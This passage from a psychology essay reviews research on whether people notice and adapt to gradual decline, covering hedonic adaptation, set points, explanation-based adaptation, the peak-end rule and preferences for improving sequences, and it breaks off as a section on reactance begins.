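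Yes-or-no facts are also easy to judge alone. In a study by Diane Lowenthal, people choosing between two candidates voted for one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a criminal conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who rated the candidates separately preferred the one with the clean record. This suggests that a single scandal will often damage an institution's reputation more than a long decline in its work, even if the decline does more harm.

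Knowledge is the easiest of the three conditions to change. A newspaper that reports a 14-month wait for a hearing could add that waits in comparable countries range from 4 to 16 months. Readers could then judge the figure much as Hsee's students judged distortion, even if they had not known the court when waits were shorter. But the comparison would not reveal a slowdown in courts everywhere, just as comparing bus services would not reveal that they were all getting worse together.

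### Do people feel a loss of autonomy directly?

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, treats autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Deci and Ryan define autonomy as acting willingly, in a way that fits one's own values. It does not require independence, so a patient who gladly follows her doctor's advice is acting autonomously. If autonomy is a basic need, thwarting it should hurt people whatever they are used to and whether or not they say they value it.

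A nurse who used to plan her own rounds might find that the hospital sets a rule for one more detail each year, until a protocol determines the order, timing and wording of everything she does. According to self-determination theory, she will feel pressured and unhappy if she doesn't endorse these rules, even if she barely remembers working without them. The opposing view is that people judge their autonomy by what is usual around them, so she will find the protocol normal if nurses on every other ward follow it too.

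Some evidence favours Deci and Ryan. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues reported that students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States who felt their needs were frustrated tended to have lower well-being, regardless of how strongly they wanted those needs met. But the students reported both their frustration and their well-being themselves, and an unhappy person may see more pressure in the same circumstances.

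Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran an experiment in an American nursing home in 1976. On one floor, staff told residents they were responsible for decisions about their own lives and gave each a plant to look after. On another, residents heard that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered the plants. Residents on the first floor became happier and more active, although they were presumably used to having decisions made for them. The study had 91 residents and one floor per condition, so something else about the floors might explain the result.

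If people judge autonomy only against their neighbours, people in countries with more of it should be no happier than people elsewhere. Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer reported in 2011, using data from 63 countries, that well-being was higher in more individualistic societies, and that individualism predicted it more consistently than wealth did. This is consistent with an inborn scale for judging autonomy, but individualism is a loose measure of autonomy as Deci and Ryan define it.

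The best-known evidence for the opposing view is Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's 1999 study of children aged seven to nine. White American children solved the most word puzzles when they had chosen the type of puzzle themselves, while Asian American children solved the most when they believed their mothers had chosen it for them. The value of choosing for oneself therefore seems to depend on what a child has learned to expect. Defenders of self-determination theory reply that the Asian American children willingly accepted their mothers' choice and so still acted autonomously.

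That is a fair reply, but it limits how well the theory applies to slow decline. If the nurse comes to agree with the protocol, she counts as autonomous under the theory even though she decides almost nothing. The evidence for an inborn need mostly concerns feeling pressured or controlled, not how many decisions a person makes for herself. The children's results suggest that people judge the latter by learned standards. People are therefore most likely to miss a gradual loss of autonomy when nobody feels forced.

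A person who feels pressured may still not feel how much the pressure has grown. *When Is More Better?* identifies reliance on feeling rather than calculation as one reason people respond weakly to differences in amount. The nurse might resent the protocol about as much when it dictates ten details of her work as when it dictates twenty.

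## Getting used to good and bad circumstances

A nurse who resents a new protocol in its first month may hardly think about it a year later, even if she still believes it made her job worse. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, which means that the emotional response to a change weakens even though the new circumstances remain.

In 1971 Brickman and Campbell based a theory of happiness on this process. They applied Helson's adaptation level, the neutral point that moves with experience, to pleasure and pain. A pay rise pleases a person because her new salary exceeds what she is used to. Once she gets used to it, the pleasure fades, and only another rise would bring it back. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that they also thought people compare themselves with others, so a rise could disappoint someone whose colleagues still earn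 more.

The theory has some odd implications. Brickman and Campbell concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything later would exceed what that person was used to. Under the theory, a government could not make people lastingly happier by improving their lives or, presumably, lastingly unhappier by letting conditions get worse. The theory goes further than the boiling frog story, since people would get used to a sudden loss as well as a slow one.

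### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the theory in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and 22 controls who had experienced neither. Everyone rated their happiness and their enjoyment of everyday activities, such as talking with a friend, on a scale from 0 to 5.

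| Average rating, 0 to 5 | Lottery winners (22) | Controls (22) | Accident victims (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in the past | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Happiness expected in the future | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Enjoyment of everyday activities | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners' average happiness was more than a point higher than the paralysed accident victims', although people often cite the study as evidence that the two groups end up about equally happy. The accident victims were also clearly less happy than the controls. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that difference as 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider large. At that size, a randomly chosen control would be happier than a randomly chosen accident victim about 70% of the time. Brickman and his colleagues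 had emphasised that the victims were happier than one might expect, since their average was above the middle of the scale. That shows that outsiders overestimate the misery of paralysis, but it doesn't show whether paralysed people regain their former happiness.

The result for the winners is weak because the groups were small. If their ratings varied about as much as those in the other comparison, the 95% interval for the difference between winners and controls runs from about 0.5 points less happy to 0.9 points happier. So winning might have raised happiness by as much as paralysis lowered it. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist and colleagues reported that Swedes who had won large prizes 5 to 22 years earlier were still more satisfied with their lives, although the effect on their happiness was smaller.

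The study also measured each person only once, so nobody knows how happy the accident victims had been before, and their high ratings of the past may partly reflect nostalgia. Their accidents had happened within the previous year, which is early to judge how far they would eventually adapt. Reviews of later studies, mostly in rehabilitation journals, have found that people with spinal cord injuries are moderately to much less happy than the general population. Diener and colleagues note that psychologists writing about adaptation rarely cited this work.

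### The set point

Brickman and Campbell thought that everyone returns to a neutral mood. Diener and colleagues reject this because most people are happy most of the time. In a World Values Survey covering many countries, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. Other researchers had therefore replaced the neutral point with a personal one. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen called it the set point, a level of happiness that depends mainly on a person's genes and that she returns to whatever happens.

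Lykken and Tellegen studied twins and estimated that genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in the stable part of well-being. Luhmann and Intelisano stress that this figure applies only to the stable part. For well-being measured in the ordinary way, the average estimate across studies is between 30 and 40%. Even a high figure would not show that people always return to the same level. Differences in height, for example, are mostly genetic, but average height rises when a whole population eats better.

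Surveys that question the same people repeatedly provide a more direct test. If set points were fixed, people's happiness relative to others should stay fairly constant. But the correlation between two measurements of well-being declines as the interval between them lengthens, and levels off at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener used a 17-year survey of Germans to compare each person's average life satisfaction in the first five years with their average in the last five. The average changed significantly for 24% of people, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%.

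Diener and colleagues accept that people have characteristic levels of happiness, or set points, but add that these levels can change and that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. They also argue that each person has several set points, because the components of well-being can change independently. In an Australian survey, for example, older people reported fewer negative feelings than younger people but also fewer positive ones.

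### Losses people do not fully adapt to

Panel surveys interview the same people every year, so researchers can compare a person's life satisfaction before and after an event. Richard Lucas and colleagues used a large German panel to study several events, and also used a British panel to study disability. Clark, Diener and colleagues also analysed the German panel in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), and found more complete adaptation than Lucas's team had.

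| Event | Lucas and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | A rise that fades within about two years | Consistent with full adaptation |
| Death of a spouse | A fall, with a recovery that takes about eight years and is not quite complete | Consistent with full adaptation |
| Divorce | A lasting fall | Consistent with full adaptation |
| Loss of a job | A lasting fall | Full adaptation to layoff is possible, but men show little adaptation to unemployment |
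| Disability | A lasting fall, with very little recovery | Not examined |

Such analyses can disagree partly because satisfaction often starts to fall before the event. Lawes (2024) cites evidence that people who lose their jobs are already less satisfied years beforehand. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7.5 out of 10 five years before she loses her job, 7.0 in the year before, 6.0 just after and 7.0 three years later. She has recovered fully if the baseline is the year before the loss, but she is still half a point down if it is five years before. A result "consistent with full adaptation" is also weak, because it means only that the data could not rule out full adaptation.

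Recovery also isn't always adaptation. If a widower remarries or a laid-off worker finds a job, his satisfaction may rise because his circumstances have improved. This could explain why Clark and colleagues found different results for layoff, which is an event, and unemployment, which is a continuing state. However, Lawes reports that people's well-being generally stays below its earlier level even after they find work again.

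Disability is a better test because it often lasts. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those certified as 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before. On a bell curve, that drop would take someone from the middle of the population to below about 88% of it.

The evidence that people fail to adapt fully is strongest for severe disability, followed by unemployment. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) quotes a later review by Diener and colleagues, which says people may not fully adapt to either even after many years. Most of the fall in well-being after the death of a spouse eventually disappears, and the evidence on divorce is mixed. The unemployment result may depend on the economy. PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* describes another German analysis in which unemployment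 caused a fairly small and temporary fall, but a larger one in the 1990s and early 2000s, when jobs were scarcer. That analysis also found the largest falls after the death of a partner or child, and no clear effect of divorce.

These are averages, and Lucas emphasised in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007) that people differ considerably in how far they adapt. Average happiness can return to its starting level while some people never recover and others end up happier than before.

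### Feelings recover before judgments

Life satisfaction is a judgment, and a person can conclude that her life has got worse without often feeling sad. Researchers therefore distinguish cognitive well-being, which includes life satisfaction, from affective well-being, which consists of moods and emotions.

In *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2011) combined longitudinal results from 188 publications, with 65,911 participants, on eight life events, including marriage, divorce, bereavement and unemployment. Affective well-being (how people feel) and cognitive well-being (how they judge their lives) followed very different courses, and for most events the effects on cognitive well-being were stronger and more consistent. An event's supposed desirability did not predict its effects. Most comparisons were between different samples, though,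 so some of the contrast could reflect who took part and when researchers questioned them.

*The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* tracks both life satisfaction and emotions in the same German panel. When people became unemployed, they were less satisfied with their lives, felt sad and anxious more often, and felt happy less often. The emotional changes did not last as long, but life satisfaction did not return to its previous level while people remained unemployed.

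Like the woman whose bad knee no longer upsets her, an unemployed man in this position can still notice and judge his situation, but he feels less strongly about it. A survey that asked only about his mood might wrongly suggest that he had accepted his situation.

Research on illness also suggests that people can be in a good mood most of the time and still place a high value on what they have lost. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to report their moods at random times for a week. The two groups' average moods were about the same. In a 2006 study by Dylan Smith and colleagues, people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, said they would give up about 15% of their remaining lives to have normal bowels. The dialysis study can't show that the patients had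 adapted, however, because it compared their moods with those of healthy people instead of with their own earlier moods.

### Two ways a feeling can fade

A fading feeling could mean that a person's reference point has moved or that she has become less sensitive. Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein distinguished these two processes in 1999. Luhmann and Intelisano give their formula for the feeling *u* that a circumstance *X* produces:

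*u* = *c* + *f*(*X* − *AL*)

*AL* is the adaptation level, and *f* converts the distance from it into a feeling. The constant *c* represents anything good or bad about the circumstance that doesn't depend on what a person is used to. Lasting pain might have a negative *c*, so that it would still be unpleasant once the adaptation level matched it.

Suppose the woman's bad knee used to work at 100 on some scale and now works at 70. For simplicity, we assume that *c* is zero and that the feeling equals the distance from the adaptation level.

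| | Knee stays at 70 | Knee falls to 60 | Knee returns to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | −30 | −40 | 0 |
| Reference point moves to 70 | 0 | −10 | +30 |
| Sensitivity falls by half | −15 | −20 | 0 |

If her reference point has moved, she no longer minds the present state, but a further fall of 10 points bothers her as much as it would have at the start. If she has become less sensitive, the further fall bothers her only half as much. The second process is more dangerous in a continuing decline, because it dulls her response to future losses as well as past ones. Most studies of life events can't distinguish the two, because they follow people after one change and don't observe how they react to the next. Some researchers would call only the first process adaptation.

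### Attend, react, explain, adapt

Neither process explains why people get used to some things faster than others. *Explaining Away* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) proposes a four-step model, called AREA, in which feelings about an event fade when people come to understand it.

1. **Attend.** People pay attention to an event if it matters to them and they don't yet understand it. An event that fails either condition gets little attention.
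2. **React.** The same two conditions produce a strong emotional reaction.
3. **Explain.** People try to work out what happened, why it happened and what it means for their goals and their view of themselves.
4. **Adapt.** If they succeed, they think about the event less often, and it affects them less when they do think about it.

Suppose a man's neighbour stops returning his greetings. He wonders what he has done, and it bothers him every morning. Then he learns that she has become hard of hearing. He stops thinking about it, even though she still doesn't greet him back.

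Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" broadly. The man might know exactly why his neighbour ignores him, but he hasn't finished explaining it if he still struggles with what that implies about him. Events are harder to explain when they are new, unexpected or uncertain, when they differ each time, or when several accounts seem equally plausible. The explanation doesn't have to be true or pleasant. Someone who fails an exam and decides that he is bad at maths feels worse at first than someone who blames bad luck, but under the model, both should adapt sooner than someone who can't decide which it was.

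Unlike Brickman and Campbell's theory, Wilson and Gilbert's model has no reference point. Wilson and Gilbert think people often react to an event without comparing it with the past.

### Experiments on uncertainty

If understanding an event weakens people's feelings about it, then understanding should shorten pleasure as well as distress. Most other theories predict that understanding makes people feel better about both good and bad events, so Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues tested mainly pleasant events, where the two predictions differ.

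In one experiment, people watched a film based on the true story of Rudy, who achieves his dream of playing college football. They then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. Some learned which account was true, and others learned only that one described Rudy and the other a teammate. Both groups were in a good mood immediately afterwards. Five minutes later, the people who didn't know which account was true were in a better mood and reported having thought about the accounts more.

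Another experiment suggests that merely seeming to have an explanation for a pleasant event is enough to reduce the good mood it brings. Students in a library received a card with a dollar coin attached. All the cards carried the same vague statements about a "Smile Society" that liked to promote acts of kindness. On some cards, the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" came before the statements. The questions added no information, but five minutes later, students who had received cards with the questions were in a less positive mood than the others.

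In one study, people enjoyed good news more when they were less sure of it. Researchers made up a rare hormone that supposedly helps people work under pressure. They told some participants that a saliva test had definitely found it, and told others that their positive result was only 70% reliable. The less certain group was in a better mood, and later remembered less of an audiobook, as one would expect if they were still thinking about the test. Wilson and Gilbert expect this benefit to disappear when the alternative is something bad, because people would then keep thinking about the bad possibility.

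A study of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, followed people with an affected parent who could take a genetic test. Those who learned that they probably carried the gene were upset at first, but a year later their well-being had returned to its starting level, and they were as happy as the people who got good news. The people whose risk remained uncertain had the lowest well-being of the three groups. This fits the model, but the researchers did not choose who stayed uncertain. According to the original 1992 report by Sandi Wiggins and colleagues, that group included some people who had decided against taking the test, and they may have differed from the others in many ways.

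The experiments on pleasant events are better controlled, but they lasted minutes and came from Wilson and Gilbert's own group. Evidence that explanation helps people recover from serious losses is mostly correlational. Bereaved people who find meaning in a death recover faster, for instance, but recovering may also make it easier to find meaning. Wilson and Gilbert acknowledge that nobody can observe explaining directly, and that their definition of it may cover too many different processes. This breadth is a weakness because a critic could not easily show that someone who has stopped caring about an event has failed to explain it.

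### A slow decline with a ready explanation

The AREA model implies that the speed of a decline matters mainly because it affects how much attention and explanation each step requires. If a town library closes one hour earlier each year, and a notice on the door always gives the budget as the reason, each change is small, resembles the last and comes with an explanation that readers already accept. Even a reader who knows the original hours may never feel more than brief irritation.

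Some invented numbers show why the feeling wouldn't build up. Suppose a service declines by 1 point a month, each point lost causes 1 unit of distress, and a share *r* of existing distress remains after each month. Distress then approaches

1 / (1 − *r*)

If people can easily explain each loss and *r* is 0.5, distress never exceeds 2 units, however far the service declines. If they find it hard to explain and *r* is 0.95, distress reaches about 17 units after 40 months. If they can't explain it at all and *r* is 1, it reaches 40. A sudden loss of 40 points would cause 40 units of distress, but with *r* at 0.5 this would drop below 2 units in five months. So a slow decline that nobody understands could eventually trouble people more than a sudden one with an obvious cause. The formula resembles the one for a reference point that follows the bus service, but here the reader can remember the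 original opening hours perfectly and still not be upset.

One example of an unexplained slow decline is tap water that tastes a little more metallic every year while the water company says that nothing has changed. Residents who care about their health have a reason to keep thinking about it. The model predicts that their worry will last if they notice the taste. If each change is too small to attract their attention, they have nothing to explain and no distress to get over.

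Traffic noise can keep annoying people for more than a year. Neil Weinstein interviewed people 4 and 16 months after a busy highway opened near their homes, and they found the noise slightly more annoying at the second interview. Wilson and Gilbert attribute this to the noise's unpredictability, since a lorry and a car horn sound different and nobody knows when the next one will come. In other studies, people adapted quickly to predictable or familiar noises. The residents knew where the noise came from, so "unexplained" has to mean "unpredictable" for Wilson and Gilbert's model to fit. But loud noise might also be inherently unpleasant, which would give it a negative *c* in Frederick and Loewenstein's formula.

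The library card experiment is a reason to be wary of official explanations. If a question-and-answer format can make a gift seem explained, a familiar-looking notice might do the same for a loss. A company that collects more personal data each year could say each time that this is "to improve your experience", and customers might stop thinking about it without learning anything. Nobody has tested this on a slow loss of privacy. The content of an explanation matters too. If a customer learns that the company sells her data to her insurer, she understands the change better, but it also becomes more relevant to her, so under the model, her reaction should be stronger at first.

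### From single lives to whole societies

Most research on hedonic adaptation concerns events with a date, such as a wedding or an accident, and events that affect individuals rather than a whole society. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (2024), most of the evidence for adaptation comes from studies that examined a single event and measured people only once. When a society declines slowly, researchers have no clear baseline and often no unaffected comparison group.

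A series of losses is somewhat closer to a slow decline than a single event is. In 1989 Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing proposed that a bad event lowers well-being only if it departs from the person's usual pattern of events. If so, people who often suffer losses should react less to the next one. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* found the reverse. People's life satisfaction fell with the first death, stayed stable through the second and third, then fell by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12 points with the fourth, fifth and sixth. These later declines were small but grew with each death, and people did not recover from the last one. The effects of repeated losses may therefore add up, even if people can adapt to a single loss.

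Comparisons between countries give some idea of how far people adapt to poor conditions they have shared for decades. If adaptation were complete, people in long-established dictatorships and democracies should be about equally happy. In surveys from 1981 to 1984, the average balance of positive over negative feelings, on a scale from −5 to +5, was 2.23 in the United States and 0.33 in Russia. Russians had lived under Soviet rule for six decades by then and had not yet gone through the upheaval of its collapse. Diener and colleagues report that countries' wealth and respect for human rights strongly predict their average well-being. Culture also matters. Around 2000, Mexicans were more satisfied with their lives than Americans despite being much poorer. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently.

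A country's average well-being can also change. Luhmann and Intelisano cite Russia and Greece, where well-being rose or fell with major economic and political changes, while it stayed fairly constant in more stable countries. These changes were large and often rapid, so they can't show how people respond to a decline of 1% a year.

Life satisfaction may be the wrong measure of how people adapt to changes in the courts, privacy or press freedom. Someone can be happy with her marriage, job and health while the courts in her country become less independent, and her rating of her life as a whole would barely reflect the change. A steady rating would therefore be weak evidence that she had adapted to it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people over many years how often they think about the courts and how they feel when they do.

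## How memory sums up a period of decline

A patient rating her hospital's past ten years in a survey has to turn dozens of visits into a single answer. The obvious method is to add up the good and bad moments, so that a longer bad spell counts for more. People's judgments of past pain often break a rule that this method implies, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity. Under this rule, extra moments of misery always make an experience worse overall, and extra moments of pleasure always make it better.

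### Adding a milder ending

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps slowly warmed the water to about 15 °C. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. The average rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.7 points during the extra 30 seconds, but the water was still painful at the end.

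The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 picked the long one, even though the short one would have meant less pain. Their choice seems to have depended on the relief at the end. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, while 6 of the other 11 chose the short one. In a replication without the running reports of discomfort, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

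Six students thought the long trial was shorter and nine noticed no difference, but on average the students knew which had lasted longer. This knowledge barely affected their choices, which had a correlation of 0.16 with judged duration and 0.80 with overall discomfort. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Kahneman and colleagues therefore regard duration neglect, the tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted, as a failure of attention. The viewers who missed slow colour changes may have forgotten the earlier colour, but most of these students knew which trial was longer and didn't use that knowledge.

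The peak-end rule describes what people use instead. In its simplest form, the remembered discomfort *M* is the average of the worst moment *W* and the last moment *L*:

*M* = (*W* + *L*) / 2

In a 1992 study, Varey and Kahneman showed people discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The last row of the table is an invented series.

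| Discomfort every 5 minutes | Total | Average | Peak-end rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

Someone who judged by the plain average would also prefer the second series to the first, so that preference can't establish the peak-end rule. A preference for the third series over the first could, because the third is worse by both total and average and better only by the peak-end rule.

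### Colonoscopy patients

Medical procedures let researchers study pain that people would have gone through anyway. In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked 154 patients to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes predicted how patients judged the whole procedure, straight afterwards and a month later. The length of the procedure had no significant effect. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the doctors and nurses in the room judged the patients' discomfort in the same way.

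Those patients had easier or harder endings by chance. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) deliberately changed the ending in a trial with 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which hurts less than moving it.

| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
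| Worst pain, 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Remembered discomfort, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Applied to these averages, the peak-end rule predicts a drop of 0.45 points in remembered discomfort. The actual drop was 0.5, which is close to the prediction but a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The extended procedure was less than a minute longer on average. Measured as average pain multiplied by duration, total suffering was slightly lower for the patients with the milder ending. The trial therefore shows that a gentler ending improves the memory, but it doesn't repeat the finding that people prefer more pain to less.

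Other results from the trial fit the rule less well. Patients' memory of the procedure correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone, and about as strongly with pain in the first three minutes as with pain in the last three (0.32). Duration hardly mattered (0.10). Nearly nine in ten patients had taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but duration mattered just as little among those who took no drugs. The difference in how many patients returned could have been due to chance, although it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories, their reasons for the examination and its results.

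### How well the rule predicts memories

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results on the peak-end rule in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022). People's overall judgment of an experience correlated with its peak and end at 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66), so these two moments account for about a third of the variation in judgments. The peak and end predicted judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the overall trend did. Duration had almost no effect.

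However, the average of the whole experience predicted judgments about as well as the peak and end, so it is hard to say that people remember only those two moments. In most experiences, a bad peak and a bad ending go with a bad average, so judging by any of the three gives similar answers. A steady decline is an exception. If a hospital's quality falls evenly from 100 to 60 over ten years, its average is 80, but its worst moment and its last are both 60. Studies of such declines would distinguish between the explanations better than most existing research does.

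### Long, mixed and unfinished episodes

Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people had anticipated. They suspected that the first moments sometimes dominate a memory, and thought the peak might count for little when hope ends in disappointment. A patient who spent years expecting a promised new wing might not remember those hopeful years as good once the hospital cancels it.

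The peak-end rule may not fully describe how people remember experiences with both good and bad parts. In a conference poster, Li and Lapate (2022) report that people's ratings of emotionally mixed sequences showed a peak-end effect but also depended on duration. Ten years of hospital visits are also mixed, so if duration counts, a long run of slightly worse visits could affect memory more than the rule predicts.

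A slow decline may also have no ending. The patient's latest visit counts as the end only because the survey arrived that week. If the nurse was kind and the wait was short, she might judge the whole decade more favourably. Research on everyday well-being has found that how well the peak-end rule works depends on how researchers phrase the question and whether they define a peak or an end as a moment, a day or a week. There is no standard way to choose among these definitions for a decade.

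The longest periods in this research are fictional lives. In 2001 Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to rate descriptions of them. People preferred a wonderful life that ended abruptly to the same life with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. They also rated a terrible life as better when it had extra, less terrible years at the end. So people can neglect duration even when judging whole lives, at least when they read about them in a paragraph. A small improvement late in a long decline might similarly lead people to judge the whole decline less harshly.

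### Preferring things to get better

People care about the direction of change as well as single moments such as the peak and the end. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) showed that people arranging a set of outcomes often want the worst first and the best last, and often prefer a rising standard of living to a falling one. Economists usually assume that people are impatient and want good things early, which implies the opposite preferences.

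Researchers asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of these students wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French one second. Seeing the dinners as a sequence made many students want the sequence to improve.

They also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with former colleagues they liked and another with an abrasive aunt who cooked badly.

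| When the two weekends take place | Put the aunt first |
|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

The last row shows that the gap between the events mattered, and it rules out simple distance from the present as the reason for the change. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people are less likely to treat events as one sequence when long delays separate them, which also leaves more room for ordinary impatience. A patient who visits her hospital twice a year might likewise think of each visit separately and never notice that they are getting worse.

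Several motives could explain why people prefer improvement. People enjoy looking forward to good things and want to get bad ones over with. They may also give extra weight to whatever comes last. Loewenstein and Prelec also offer an explanation that combines adaptation with loss aversion. If people get used to each level, they experience a falling sequence as a series of losses and a rising one as a series of gains. On this account, a slow decline should hurt repeatedly if people notice each step.

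All of these choices concerned future events. In another study, by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, most people preferred rising wages to flat or falling ones for an otherwise identical job, even though money received earlier can earn interest. The wages would be paid over years, but participants saw the whole sequence at once and never lived through it, so the result gives little evidence about what they would remember.

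### The speed of change

Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, proposed that satisfaction depends on three things: the level of an outcome, its distance from a reference point, and the speed at which it is changing. A simple version is

*S* = *a* × *x* + *b* × (*x* − *R*) + *c* × (d*x*/d*t*)

where *x* is the current level, *R* is the reference point and d*x*/d*t* is the change per unit of time, which is negative in a decline. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are positive. Two hospitals that have both fallen from 80 to 60 differ in the last term if one took two years and the other took twenty. The first was losing 10 points a year and the second 1 point, so the speed of the decline lowered satisfaction ten times as much at the first hospital.

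In one of Hsee and Abelson's experiments, people played a game in which their chance of winning rose or fell at one of three speeds. According to Loewenstein and Prelec, players were more satisfied when their chances were rising, and this difference was larger when the chances changed faster. *Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009) reports two further studies, with different methods, in which speed predicted people's satisfaction with their progress even after accounting for how far they were from their goal.

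The formula predicts that patients will react more strongly to a fast decline while it is happening. Once both hospitals stop declining, the last term is zero and only the level and the reference point matter, so patients should eventually be equally dissatisfied with both hospitals if they compare them with the same standard.

How much the speed of a change matters also depends on the situation. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* (Hsee, Abelson and Salovey, 1991), a questionnaire study, found that speed counted for more when an outcome was described as a change, when people valued it for its own sake, and when they controlled it themselves. Patients don't control hospital waits, and newspapers often report only the current figure, so both conditions should shift attention to the level. That would help people object to a slow decline, but a level such as 64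 days is hard to judge without a comparison.

### Opposite predictions for a slow decline

If people prefer improvement, they should dislike a steady decline even when it is slow, because things keep getting worse. But they should react only weakly to a slow decline if their reaction depends on how fast things change. The peak-end rule can support either prediction, depending on whether people recall the state of the service or how they felt about it.

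Suppose a hospital starts at 100 points and loses 40, either all at once or at 1 point a month for 40 months. As in the earlier example of easily explained losses, each lost point adds 1 unit of distress, and the accumulated distress halves each month.

| Over 40 months | Sudden loss | Slow loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total distress | 80 | 78 |
| Distress in the worst month | 40 | 2 |
| Distress in the last month | 0 | 2 |
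| Peak-end rule applied to distress | 20 | 2 |
| Peak-end rule applied to the hospital's quality | 60 | 60 |

A patient who remembers how she felt would judge the sudden loss ten times as harshly as the slow one, although both caused almost the same total distress. A patient who remembers the hospital's quality would judge them equally, because the lowest and final quality were 60 in both. The slow loss gave her better care for most of the period, but this doesn't affect a judgment made by the peak-end rule. The boiling frog story therefore follows from the rule only if people's feelings fade quickly and they judge the past by those feelings.

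No experiment lasting 40 months has included either kind of patient. The cold-water trials lasted up to 90 seconds, and the colonoscopies about an hour at most. Redelmeier and colleagues followed their patients for a median of 5.3 years, but they were testing whether the memory of one procedure affected a later decision, not how people sum up several years. Hsee and Abelson's tests of speed used a game and hypothetical outcomes.

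The best evidence on how people sum up several years comes from voters. Studies of American presidential elections have found that economic growth in the election year affects the result far more than growth over the whole term. Surveys and experiments published in 2014 by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz help explain this. People said they meant to judge a president on the whole term, but they used the final year because they could recall it more easily. They stopped giving the final year extra weight when Healy and Lenz showed them the cumulative figure. Someone who judged a slow decline in the same way would notice the small loss of the last year instead of the large total loss.

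## Resisting a loss of freedom or becoming resigned to it

Someone who knows exactly how far things have declined may still do nothing about it. The tenant with mould on his wall saw it spreading and hated it, but stopped writing to his landlord. Some people in his position fight harder as conditions get worse, and others decide that the wall never mattered much. Psychologists have studied all three reactions, mostly in people who lose a freedom.

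### When people fight back

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or think they are about to, become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes the theory as a sequence in which a person has a freedom, something threatens it, reactance arises, and the person tries to get the freedom back.

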